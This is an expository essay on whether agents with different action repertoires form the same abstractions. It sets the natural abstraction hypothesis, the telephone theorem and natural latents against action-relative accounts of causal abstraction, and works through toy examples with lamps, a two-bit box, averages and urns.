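# Do agents that can act on the world in different ways form the same abstractions?

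## The two claims and the terms they use

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about its detailed state and drops the rest. For example, "the room is at 20 degrees" leaves out the motion of every molecule in the air. Any agent of limited size has to summarise in this way, and there are two rival claims about which summaries it will form. The first is that the environment determines which summaries are useful, so capable agents of any kind should arrive at the same ones. The second is that the useful summaries depend on what the agent can do to the system.

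Suppose forty lamps light a hall, each with its own brightness. Alice and Bob stand in the street with the same view of the hall and share a light meter, which measures the total light coming through the windows. Alice has a master dimmer that scales all forty lamps by the same factor, while Bob has a separate switch for every lamp. Should they describe the hall in the same way?

The *micro-state* of the hall is its full state, here the list of forty brightness levels. A *macro-variable* groups many micro-states together. Total brightness is one, since many different lists add up to the same total. An *intervention* is an action that changes a variable from outside rather than just observing its value, as when Bob switches off lamp 17. An agent's *action repertoire* is the set of interventions it can make.

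Alice loses nothing by describing the hall with a single number, the total, because two micro-states with the same total give the same reading at every setting of her dimmer. Bob has a use for forty numbers because he can switch off a single lamp, such as lamp 17, and learn how bright it was from the drop in the meter reading. His grouping of the micro-states is a *refinement* of hers: it separates every pair that hers separates, and also some pairs that hers does not. Alice's number is also *translatable* into Bob's terms because it is the sum of his forty numbers, though his numbers can't be recovered from that sum.

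### Information that stays relevant far away

The observer-independent account is usually called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has done most of the work on it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic's post, summarizes it as the claim that fairly low-dimensional summaries capture the information relevant for prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because people could more easily interpret and direct an AI system that shared their concepts.

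Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, break this into four claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small set of information. The second is that the items in this set are nearly discrete. For example, a rotating gear has a speed and a temperature, and agents track one or both, but not some arbitrary weighted sum of the two. The third is that general-purpose systems can learn any item in the set once they encounter it, much as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept after a few examples. The fourth is that the first three claims apply to both humans and machine-learning models.

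The argument for expecting convergence starts from the way noise hides small details. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track the cat's individual hairs, because noise obscures the effects of each hair before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. Information about the cat's position and direction does reach the mouse. The same would be true for an animal with quite different goals. Children also provide some everyday evidence for convergence. They learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have most of the candidate concepts. But children have much the same hands and legs as the adults who teach them, so their quick word-learning is consistent with both claims.

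Wentworth's telephone theorem gives "relevant far away" a precise meaning. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the successive copies, where each player hears only the previous copy. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. It never rises along the chain, because no copy can contain more information about the original than the copy it came from. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. Far down the line, whatever information remains therefore passes through each further step almost intact.

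If a step loses no information, someone who hears Mₙ and someone who hears Mₙ₊₁ must assign the same probabilities to the possible originals. Each listener can compute these probabilities from what they hear, so the probabilities are a conserved quantity, one that has the same value on both sides of the step and carries all the surviving information.

For example, suppose a message consists of a colour, red or blue, and a mark, cross or circle, with all four combinations equally likely. Players always pass on the colour correctly but swap the mark one time in ten. The original message contains 2 bits of information. About 1.53 bits remain after one step, about 1.01 after ten, and roughly 1.0001 after twenty. The colour is the conserved quantity, and by then almost no information about the mark remains.

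In physical systems, the "messages" are successive layers of matter around a region, or successive moments in time. A sealed box of gas keeps its energy, its volume and its number of molecules, while collisions scramble nearly everything else. A quantity doesn't have to be exactly conserved at each step, as long as it becomes conserved in the limit. Suppose somebody cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, with an independent error each time, then cuts two to match each of those, and so on. No single string preserves the original length, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, because the number of independent errors doubles every time. The final average is about as close to the original length as a single string cut to match it directly.

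Lang's note *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* contains an exact version for variables with finitely many values. In this version, I(M₀; Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1 and each function keeps all the information its message contains about M₀. As in the informal argument, the proof takes fₙ(Mₙ) to be the probability distribution of M₀ given Mₙ. In the later joint work that replaces this note, Jenner and colleagues also prove a limiting version, in which the sequence fₙ(Mₙ) converges.

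The same three researchers doubt that the theorem supports much of the hypothesis. The result depends on how one divides the world into variables. They imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. If the variables are the two positions, each contains information about the other. If the variables are the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which physicists use just as readily, the shared information disappears. The theorem also concerns an infinite limit, whereas most useful abstractions apply at intermediate distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy. Nor does the mathematics show that the information that survives is low-dimensional or comes in discrete items. Wentworth has since conceded that he claimed too much about low dimension.

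They also raise an objection about translation. Two agents may hold exactly the same information in codes so different that converting one into the other is computationally infeasible, as with a cipher that is easy to apply but too hard to undo. These agents have the same abstraction by the standards of information theory, but in ordinary speech one would hesitate to say so.

### Natural latents and guaranteed translation

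The more recent *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) drops the chain and compares two agents directly. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models contain observable parts X₁ and X₂, and latents, which are unobserved variables that an agent posits to explain what it observes. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but their latents may be entirely different. The question is when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has chosen.

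The answer rests on two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, since a person who knew the bias would learn nothing about the next roll from the last.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch is enough to work it out.

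A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk alone is enough for a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. In the exact case, Λ′ can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. The observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two computed values must also be independent given Λ. But those values are always equal, and two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. So for each value of Λ there is just one value of Λ′.

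The set-up requires Bob's latent to mediate between X₁ and X₂, since otherwise it would not explain how they are related. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it and translation is guaranteed. Translation is guaranteed only if Alice's latent is natural. Bob can choose X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he can choose X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

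Exact natural latents are rare, so it matters a lot how well the theorem holds when its conditions are only nearly met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias Carol does not know, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and records the median of each batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because a nearly fair coin can favour heads in one batch and tails in the next. On average, someone who has seen the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough check gives about the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only for coins within 0.03 of fair. These coins make up about 6 per cent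 of the possibilities, and each leaves up to one bit of uncertainty.

The general bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. This guarantee does not hold in reverse. The median is not a natural latent, because even after we know which side won, the exact number of heads in one batch still helps predict the other batch.

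A related problem about approximation took much longer. Wentworth and Lorell had also been using a looser kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. Once X₁ is known, X₂ must add no further information about the latent, and vice versa, but neither observable has to determine it. They conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, there is also an approximate deterministic one, which each observable nearly determines. In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a counterexample to an intermediate result that the proof relied on, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof.

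In August 2026, Lorell used language models to help write a new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that the best deterministic latent has a total error of at most a constant times that of the stochastic one. Contributors have since reduced the constant from 1,771 to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that its true value is near 2. With a constant of 96, a very good stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the deterministic error is at most 0.96 bits, and the variable in question may contain only one bit of information. The translation theorem of 2025 uses the deterministic conditions from the start and does not depend on this proof.

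It does depend on the two agents making the same predictions over the same observables, split into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Near agreement is not enough. In a known counterexample, X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million bits. Alice is almost sure that X₂ is a copy of X₁, and Bob is almost sure that they are unrelated, but each allows a one-in-a-billion chance that the other is right. By the usual measure, their predictions then differ by less than 30 bits, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole string and Bob's is empty.

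The theorem does not include actions either. It applies well enough to Alice and Bob as long as they stand in the street and touch nothing. With steady lamps, the total brightness is a natural latent over successive meter readings, and Bob's forty numbers determine it. The theorem has no bearing on whether Alice would ever want the extra detail in Bob's description. Its assumptions no longer hold once the two start using their controls, because Bob's readings then include the drops that follow when he switches off single lamps, and no setting of Alice's dimmer could produce that series. The brightness of lamp 17 was already lost in the total before Bob acted, but his switch made it relevant.

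### Summaries relative to what an agent can do

In the action-relative account, two micro-states belong together for an agent when no sequence of actions in its repertoire would lead to different observations from the two states. This grouping is the agent's *action-relative partition*. According to the account, useful summaries follow this partition, so two agents with the same sensors but different repertoires should generally summarise the same system differently.

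The American psychologist James Gibson stated the idea earlier and coined the word *affordance* for what an environment allows an animal to do. A flat, rigid surface at the height of an adult's knee affords sitting to the adult and climbing to a toddler. Gibson thought animals perceive the world in terms of affordances. He did not consider them subjective, because whether a ledge can hold a particular body depends on the ledge and the body, not on whether anyone notices. Likewise, the partition in the action-relative account is a matter of fact once the system, the sensors and the repertoire are specified, so two agents that share all three should also share the partition.

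Research on causal models offers a test of whether a summary is good enough for a given set of actions. A causal model has an equation for each variable that determines its value from the values of others, and an intervention replaces that equation with a chosen value. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a test in 2017 for when one such model summarises another, and Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate it as a comparison of two routes. Given an intervention on the micro-variables, one can carry it out in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or translate it into an action on the macro-variables and carry that out in the coarse model. The summary passes if both routes give the same probabilities for every intervention on a stated list. This is the *consistency condition*, and the interventions on the list are the *allowed interventions*. Beckers and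 Halpern remark that the list might consist of those "under our control".

Their voting example shows how much the list matters. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition, and the campaign in favour can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model that keeps only the three group totals and the winner passes the test if the advertisements are the only things anyone can set. It fails if a canvasser can also change the vote of voter number 3. That change doesn't correspond well to any action on the group totals, because the new total depends on how the other 32 members of the group voted.

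In another of their examples, the detailed model has the velocity, height and mass of an object, and the coarse model has only its kinetic and potential energy. The energies are a sound summary if an agent can only set all three quantities together, but not if it can also set the mass by itself. Changing the mass alone alters both energies by amounts that depend on the velocity and height, so no single action in the coarse model matches it.

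This gives the action-relative account an exact form but falls well short of proving it. The consistency condition determines which summaries are adequate for a set of actions, but not which summary an agent will learn, and an agent may well learn a finer one than its actions require. Beckers and Halpern also point out that a short list of allowed interventions hardly constrains the coarse model. If doing nothing is the only allowed "intervention", two unrelated models can each pass as a summary of the other, given suitably chosen probabilities. They therefore define stricter notions. In the one they call strong abstraction, the two routes must agree for every detailed intervention that has a counterpart in the coarse model, whether or not anyone can perform it. Someone who believes in observer-independent abstractions could reasonably say that these are the summaries to look for, and that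 an agent with few available actions can simply manage with a summary that meets a weaker condition. Wentworth's appeal to the general capability of advanced agents suggests a similar view.

### Three outcomes

A comparison of two agents' abstractions can have three outcomes, and each bears differently on the two accounts. People tend to report only whether the abstractions converged.

The agents may have *identical variables*, meaning that each agent's variables are a function of the other's, so both separate the same micro-states. The theorem on natural latents implies this if both agents use natural latents over the same observables. If agents with very different repertoires regularly had identical variables, even where their action-relative partitions differed, that would be strong evidence against the action-relative account.

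Two agents may instead have selected different abstractions from one shared list. An engineer tracks the speed of the gear and a fire inspector tracks its temperature. Neither can work out the other's number from their own, so translation fails in both directions, yet each would understand the other's variable after a brief explanation. The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for this. In Jenner and colleagues' breakdown of the hypothesis, cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions, and a difference in repertoire may simply determine which subset is worth having. An experiment that finds such a difference shows that actions affect which abstractions agents select, but it is not evidence against a shared list.

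Or the agents may have *groupings that cut across each other*. Beckers and Halpern describe a square grid of 10,000 pixels, each black or white. Suppose one agent's only variable is the number of black pixels in the upper half, and the other's is the number in the left half. The two counts can differ by at most 2,500, but neither determines the other. Some pictures that are the same to the first agent are different to the second, and vice versa, so neither partition refines the other. If capable agents with different repertoires generally ended up with groupings like these and kept them, the observer-independent account would be wrong about those agents.

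The second and third outcomes are easy to confuse. Any two partitions have a common refinement, which separates whatever either of them separates. For the grid, we can list the number of black pixels in each quarter, and both agents' variables are then sums of entries from that list. A defender of shared abstractions can always build such a list after the fact, and if the list can grow without limit, the hypothesis rules out nothing. It rules something out only if the list is short, its items are nearly discrete, and somebody derived it from the system before looking at what the agents learned. The telephone theorem and the natural latent conditions are attempts at such a derivation. In the hall, they pick out the total light, which is on both Alice's and Bob's lists, and leave out the thirty-nine other numbers that can be found only with Bob's switches.

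## A two-bit box and two averages, worked in full

The lit hall has too many micro-states to list, so it helps to have a system with only four. Imagine a sealed box that holds two bits, a and b. Its maker tossed a fair coin for each bit, and neither has changed since. On the outside are a lamp and three buttons. Button P lights the lamp for a moment if a is 1, button Q does so if b is 1, and button R does so if a and b differ. If nobody presses anything, the lamp stays dark. (The box is an invented illustration and does not come from the literature.)

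| a | b | Press P | Press Q | Press R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | dark | dark | dark |
| 0 | 1 | dark | lit | lit |
| 1 | 0 | lit | dark | lit |
| 1 | 1 | lit | lit | dark |

Alice can press only P, Bob only Q and Carol only R. Dan can only watch. All four see the lamp equally well.

Suppose Alice presses P twice and gets readings X₁ and X₂. Both match a, so she can work out a from either one. Once she knows a, neither reading gives her more information about the other. So a is a natural latent between her readings. The same reasoning gives b for Bob and, for Carol, a bit d that is 1 if a and b differ. Dan's lamp is always dark, so the only natural latent between his readings is a constant, which carries no information.

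This fits a general rule from Wentworth and Lorell. Two observables have an exact natural latent if and only if some function of one always equals some function of the other, and the observables are independent given that common value. For Alice, Bob and Carol, the common value is the reading itself.

None of the three bits translates into another. One box in four has both a = 1 and d = 1, as with two independent fair coins, and the same is true of the other pairs of bits. Knowing a therefore leaves a full bit of uncertainty about b, and also about d. But any two of the bits determine the third. For example, if a and d are both 1, b must be 0. There are exactly three ways to divide four micro-states into two pairs, and each of the three button-pressers has a different one.

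The probabilities give no reason to treat a and b as the real list and Carol's d as something derived from it. The bits a and d are also two independent fair coins, and b is 1 exactly when they differ. A box that stored a and d, with its buttons rewired to suit, would behave identically. A defender of shared abstractions could reasonably point out that the original box stores a and b in separate places and doesn't store d anywhere, but that is a fact about the inside of the box, and the lamp readings don't depend on it.

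Fair coins are also the extreme case. If b were 1 in only one box in ten, d would equal a in the other nine, and knowing a would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about d instead of 1. At one box in a hundred, this would fall to about 0.08 bits, and Alice and Carol would have nearly the same abstraction. Different repertoires lead to unrelated summaries only if the system varies enough in respects that only one repertoire picks up.

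### Larger repertoires and finer partitions

If Alice also gets button Q, she can tell all four micro-states apart, so her new partition refines both her old one and Bob's. In general, if repertoire A is contained in repertoire B, B's action-relative partition refines A's.

If B groups two micro-states together, no sequence of B's actions leads to different observations from them. Every sequence of A's actions is also a sequence of B's, so none of A's sequences leads to different observations either, and A groups the two micro-states together too. Each of B's groups therefore lies inside one of A's, and anyone who knows which of B's groups the system is in can work out which of A's it is in. The same proof works for systems that involve chance, with "different probabilities of observations" in place of "different observations". It assumes that both agents have the same sensors and that B's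 extra actions don't disable the ones it shares with A.

Nested repertoires thus guarantee translation only from the agent with more actions to the agent with fewer. If neither repertoire contains the other, there may be no translation in either direction, as with Alice's P and Bob's Q.

An agent's partition depends on which micro-states its actions can separate, so a larger repertoire need not bring a finer partition. Adding R to P and Q, for example, leaves the partition unchanged. Different actions can also give the same partition. A button that lit the lamp when a was 0 would be a different button from P, but its owner would group the micro-states just as Alice does. And one agent's partition can refine another's even if its repertoire doesn't contain the other's. In the hall, Alice's dimmer is not one of Bob's switches, yet his partition refines hers.

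An agent with two actions can also learn more than two agents with one action each. Suppose the box has a fourth button, S, which silently swaps a and b. An agent who has only S never sees the lamp light up and learns nothing. Alice, with only P, learns a. But an agent with both can read both bits by pressing P, then S, then P again. Its partition is finer than any that could be built from the two separate ones. A shared list compiled by pooling what different agents have found can therefore miss distinctions that only an agent with both actions can make.

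The rule applies to partitions, not to what an agent with limited memory chooses to keep. Alice, who has only P, stores a. An agent who has both P and Q but can store only one bit may store b. In that case, neither stored bit translates into the other, even though the second agent's repertoire includes Alice's.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) give a more everyday example in *Phenomenological Causality*. People rarely distinguish a quantity from a good instrument's reading of it. If the reading always matches the quantity exactly, observation alone can't tell the two apart or show which of them influences a third variable. The distinction matters only to someone who can make the two differ, for example by warming a thermometer in the hand while the room stays cold, and who therefore treats them as two variables instead of one.

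### Why the natural latent theorem still holds

Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent, and the theorem from the previous section guarantees that natural latents translate into each other. The theorem is not at fault, but the reason is slightly subtle. Alice and Bob even have the same statistics on paper, since each expects a lamp that lights every time in half of all boxes and never in the other half. But the theorem requires equal probabilities for the *same* observables, and Alice's first reading is not the same variable as Bob's. In a box with a = 1 and b = 0, her lamp lights up and his does not. Their actions have produced different data, so the premise fails. (A researcher who compared only the form of their latents, and not the values on the same boxes, would wrongly conclude that they had the same abstraction.)

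Wentworth and Lorell allow each agent to have other observables on which the two disagree, as long as the theorem is applied only to the ones they share. Alice and Bob share only the untouched lamp. The theorem holds for the lamp, but it guarantees only the translation of a constant.

We can restore the premise by defining the observable for each round as a complete list of what P, Q and R would do if pressed. If Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to these lists, they agree on observables in the sense the theorem needs. Each list determines both a and b, and for someone who knows both bits, the first round's list gives no further information about the second's. The natural latent is now the pair (a, b), and any latent that explains how the rounds are related must determine it. Alice can hold such a model without being able to press Q, because she can treat b as a random bit she cannot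 observe.

But Alice's observations alone would not produce this agreement, because they are equally consistent with a box in which b always equals a, or in which Q does nothing. She could learn which box she has from Bob, by opening it, or by generalising from other boxes that she knows better. Each of these is plausible for capable agents, but none is part of the theorem. The observer-independent account therefore needs a separate reason to expect agents to agree about the results of actions that some of them cannot take.

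The natural latent also depends on how the data are divided into observables. If an agent has both P and Q and presses both in each round, her natural latent is the pair. If she presses P in the first round and Q in the second, she learns just as much about the box, but the two readings are independent, so there is no correlation for a latent to explain.

### Two averages that cause each other

The buttons P, Q and R reveal a bit without altering it. When actions change the system, agents can also disagree about what causes what. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show this with four quantities. X₁ causes Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁, and Y₂ causes X₂, with X₂ = Y₂. The macro-variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys.

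Suppose that X₁ and Y₁ are both 4, and X₂ and Y₂ are both 6, so both averages are 5. Here is what happens if somebody raises one of the quantities by 2:

| Action | Average of the Xs | Average of the Ys |
|---|---|---|
| Raise X₁ | 6 | 6 |
| Raise Y₁ | 5 | 6 |
| Raise X₂ | 6 | 5 |
| Raise Y₂ | 6 | 6 |

Alice can act on X₁ and Y₁. When she raises the X average, the Y average rises too, but when she raises the Y average, the X average doesn't change. She concludes that the X average causes the Y average. Bob can act on X₂ and Y₂, and he finds the reverse. Neither is mistaken. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that which average is the cause depends on what an agent can do, not on the system alone.

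The size of the effect is just as indeterminate, because there are different ways to raise the X average by 1. Adding 2 to X₁ raises the Y average by 1, adding 2 to X₂ leaves it unchanged, and adding 4 to X₂ while subtracting 2 from X₁ lowers it by 1. The Y average can change by any amount, depending on the combination of changes to X₁ and X₂.

One could try to define the effect of the average without saying how anyone changes it. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) discusses the usual assumption that an intervention on an aggregate cuts every component off from its ordinary causes, even if the experimenter directly controls only the aggregate. This assumption is strong, but weakening it risks mistaking a common cause for an effect. In the weakest version, "setting" the average would just mean selecting the cases in which it already has the desired value. *Lost in Aggregation* rejects this as confusing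 sampling with experimentation. It would not help Alice and Bob either, because the two averages are always equal in the untouched system. Selecting cases with a high X average therefore also selects cases with a high Y average, and vice versa.

A good reply in defense of natural abstractions is that the average was never one in this system. Suppose X₁ and Y₂ are independent fair bits and nobody intervenes. The two Xs are then an exact copy of the two Ys, so the pairs share 2 bits of information. The average is 0, ½ or 1, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so it contains 1.5 bits. It is redundant because either pair determines it. But when the average is ½, it doesn't determine which of the two values is 1, and looking at the Xs would reveal this about the Ys. That is one extra bit half the time, so the average fails the mediation condition by 0.5 bit. The natural latent is the pair of individual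 values, and Alice and Bob agree that X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂.

The reply gets stronger for larger systems. With 40 such bits, the average would contain about 3.7 of the 40 bits of information, and mediation would fail by about 36 bits.

But it requires agents who can see the individual values. If their instruments show only the two averages, the readings are always equal while nobody intervenes, and the average satisfies both conditions exactly. Alice and Bob then have the same natural latent but still disagree about which average drives the other, and neither would find a reason to doubt their conclusion in their own experiments. So a natural latent can determine which variable to use without determining what will happen when somebody acts on it.

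*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), in which Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the consistency condition, contains a theorem about two groups of micro-variables whose averages, unlike those in the example, form a sound causal model. If adding a unit to any one of the Xs raises the sum of the Ys by the same amount, agents with quite different means of raising the X average would all find the same effect on the Y average. The problem in the example arises because the components have unequal effects and the agents have access to different ones.

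### Causes defined by elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia turn cases like this into a definition of cause. They start from a set of *elementary actions*, the basic operations an agent can perform on a system. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation. In a statistical version, the relation is the probability of Y given X. With more than two variables, each elementary action may alter only one variable's mechanism. Textbooks often define an intervention on X as an action that affects other variables only through X. Using this to define causation would be circular, because applying the test requires already knowing what causes what.

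Alice's two actions fit the definition. Raising X₁ changes the X average and keeps the two averages equal, while raising Y₁ doesn't change the X average and makes the two averages unequal. An agent who could act on all four quantities could change either average without changing the other. By the definition, neither average would then cause the other, and the agent would have to work with the four components.

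For many physical systems, the elementary actions are obvious, and everyone would choose the same ones. In one real experiment, a child places a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers further along measure its speed. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on them. Moving the light barriers changes how the measured speed depends on the starting position, but not the starting positions themselves. To change the distribution of speeds while keeping the relation from speed back to starting position, someone would have to make both changes and tune one to the other. The starting position therefore causes the speed, and it's hard to imagine a human experimenter whose available actions would suggest otherwise.

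Their urn is much less intuitive. It contains red and blue balls, and the four elementary actions are exchanging a red ball for a blue one, exchanging a blue ball for a red one, adding a red ball, and removing a red ball. If the urn starts with five balls of each colour, exchanging a red ball for a blue one gives six blue and four red. Either exchange changes the number of blue balls but preserves the rule that the two numbers add up to ten. Adding or removing a red ball changes the rule but not the number of blue balls. So the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. This is odd because, if the urn stood for a chemical reaction that turns red molecules into blue ones, the product would cause the raw material.

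The exchanges are symmetric between the two colours, and they count as interventions on blue only because the agent's other actions add or remove red balls. If the agent could add and remove blue balls instead, the arrow would point from red to blue. Janzing and Garrido Mejia extend the urn to a long row of colours. Each exchange replaces a ball with one of a neighbouring colour, and the agent can add or remove only balls of the colour at one end of the row. Moving that ability to the other end reverses every arrow. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this conflicts with the usual picture of each causal link as an independent mechanism.

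The urn example challenges the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it might seem to. An agent who can add red balls and one who can add blue balls both count the red balls and the blue balls, so they have the same variables. They differ only about the direction of the causal arrow between them. The hypothesis, as Wentworth and his critics state it, is about which variables agents form, so someone could fully accept it and still hold that causal direction depends on the agent.

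Causal direction depends on circumstances as well as on the agent's repertoire of actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a hutch of rabbits with two variables, the total food eaten in a day and the food eaten per rabbit. Whether food is plentiful or short, the keeper can change the number of rabbits, change the supply of food or give the rabbits an appetiser. When food is plentiful, extra rabbits raise the total but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetiser raises both, so consumption per rabbit causes total consumption. When food is short, the appetiser does nothing. Extra rabbits now lower the amount per rabbit and leave the total unchanged, while extra food raises both, so total consumption causes consumption per rabbit.

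Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave open what makes an action elementary and say that the answer must come from outside their framework. A critic could object that this only moves the problem, since an agent who redescribed her actions could get different causes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia do give two reasons to take the resulting arrows seriously. First, if other variables in the world control the elementary actions, the arrows inside the system combine with the ordinary causal links outside it into one graph that gets the statistical dependences right. Second, an action that alters a single mechanism still alters at most one after we drop some variables from the description, provided that none of the dropped variables is a common cause of those that remain.

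In the journal version, *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) say more plainly than in the 2022 version that the interface between a system and an outside agent defines these causal relations. How much this helps the action-relative account depends on what makes an action "elementary". The 2022 version points to quantum computing, where the laws of physics determine which operations are simple. Agents with different bodies should still agree about causes if physics ranks actions the same way for all of them, but they may disagree if the ranking depends on their limbs and tools.

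### Which actions count as interventions

The disputes so far have assumed that the parties know which variable each action changes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that this is often unclear, and begin with an imagined conversation. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and doesn't know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and says that if he sets B to 5, A will keep varying as before. He does something after which B is always 5 and A is always 1. She answers that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again, A varies as before, and she says this proves her right. Had she believed that B causes A, she could have dismissed the second attempt by saying that he had intervened on A as well.

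Sofia counts an action as an intervention only if the result matches what her model implies for that intervention. By this standard, every causal model that fits the passive data is correct, and no experiment can refute it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the standard is hard to avoid. They list four requirements for a rule that decides which actions count as which interventions in a model:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model gives for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
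- An action can't count as two interventions for which the model gives different results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under discussion.
- An action that creates dependences that the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Each of the four requirements sounds reasonable, but Sofia's rule is the only one that meets them all for any action that affects the variables. Suppose we count some action as setting B to 5. By the fourth requirement, its results are compatible with the graph, so some intervention in the model, perhaps a contrived one on several variables at once, reproduces them exactly. By the first, the action also counts as that intervention. By the third, it still counts as setting B to 5 when we consider the other intervention too. By the second, the two interventions must have the same results.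 So the action can count as setting B to 5 only if the model's forecast for setting B to 5 came true.

To make a causal model refutable, we have to give up at least one requirement. One option is to rule out contrived interventions as explanations. Another is to count only the simplest way of making a given change, an idea similar to elementary actions. Under the second option, whether an abstraction is good can depend on which actions are easy. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a person who can go to any of six places, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, two places bring a reward and one brings a penalty, and on the right it is the other way round. A coarse model keeps only "left" or "right", and gives a two-thirds chance of a reward on the left. If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three places at random, the coarse model is correct. If the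 simplest way is instead the one with the fewest steps, and the nearest place has the penalty on the left and a reward on the right, the person always gets a penalty on the left and a reward on the right, and the coarse model is wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues also find that a causal model must meet more conditions as the set of actions grows. For an agent that can only watch, every model that fits the observations is valid. This agrees with the refinement rule, but in one of their examples the ability to set two variables at once favours a coarser model. Let X₃ be the sum of X₁ and X₂ plus some noise, and suppose an agent can set X₁, X₂ or both. If every action that fixes X₁ counts as an intervention on X₁ alone, the detailed model fails, because some of these actions also fix X₂. A model with only the sum and X₃ passes, because X₃ depends on the sum however the agent produced it. An observer-independent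 account would yield the same sum.

The circularity is also a problem for the consistency condition, which compares interventions in a detailed model with interventions in a coarse one. The condition assumes we know which actions carry out the detailed interventions. To find out, we might need a still more detailed model, and so on. Jørgensen and colleagues think this regress stops in a few special cases, such as artificial neural networks, where a programmer can set a single unit's activity directly and know exactly what has changed.

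The action-relative partition avoids the problem because its definition mentions only actions and observations. Alice doesn't need to decide whether pressing P is an intervention on a, on the lamp or on something else. It is enough that the lamp lights for two of the four micro-states and stays dark for the other two. She and Bob can fully agree on which micro-states each of them can separate and still have no neutral way to settle whether one average causes the other.

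## Gases and spins under different degrees of control

The box with three buttons was invented, and a defender of observer-independent abstractions would rather argue from a real system such as a gas, which is John Wentworth's standard example in *The Plan* (2025). Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, and every collision multiplies it. Before long, only the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules, which are conserved, would still be useful for prediction. Temperature and pressure add no information because both follow from these three quantities. Wentworth concludes that a human, an alien and a superintelligence should all summarise the gas in the same way, however differently their minds work.

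Billiard balls show how fast the detail disappears. If a row of balls stand ten diameters apart and a player shoots the first one along the row, a small error in the direction of one ball produces an error about ten times as large in the direction of the next. A player who aims to within a billionth of a radian therefore cannot predict the direction after about nine collisions, and each further decimal place of accuracy adds only one more collision. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second. But an observer who is wrong by 1 per cent about the total energy of an isolated gas is still wrong by 1 per cent an hour later.

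### Caring about a single molecule

Martín Soto, who has discussed the hypothesis with Wentworth, doubted that this makes pressure natural for everyone. He suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns. An agent that cared about the exact position of a particular molecule would have no use for it.

Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature remain the right summary even for this agent, if it has to predict the molecule's position from earlier measurements of the gas. Its best forecast is that the molecule could be anywhere in the container, and no other feasible measurement would improve that forecast. He allowed one exception, for someone who wants to know only the tenth binary digit of the position, because they can't do better than a coin toss and so need no summary.

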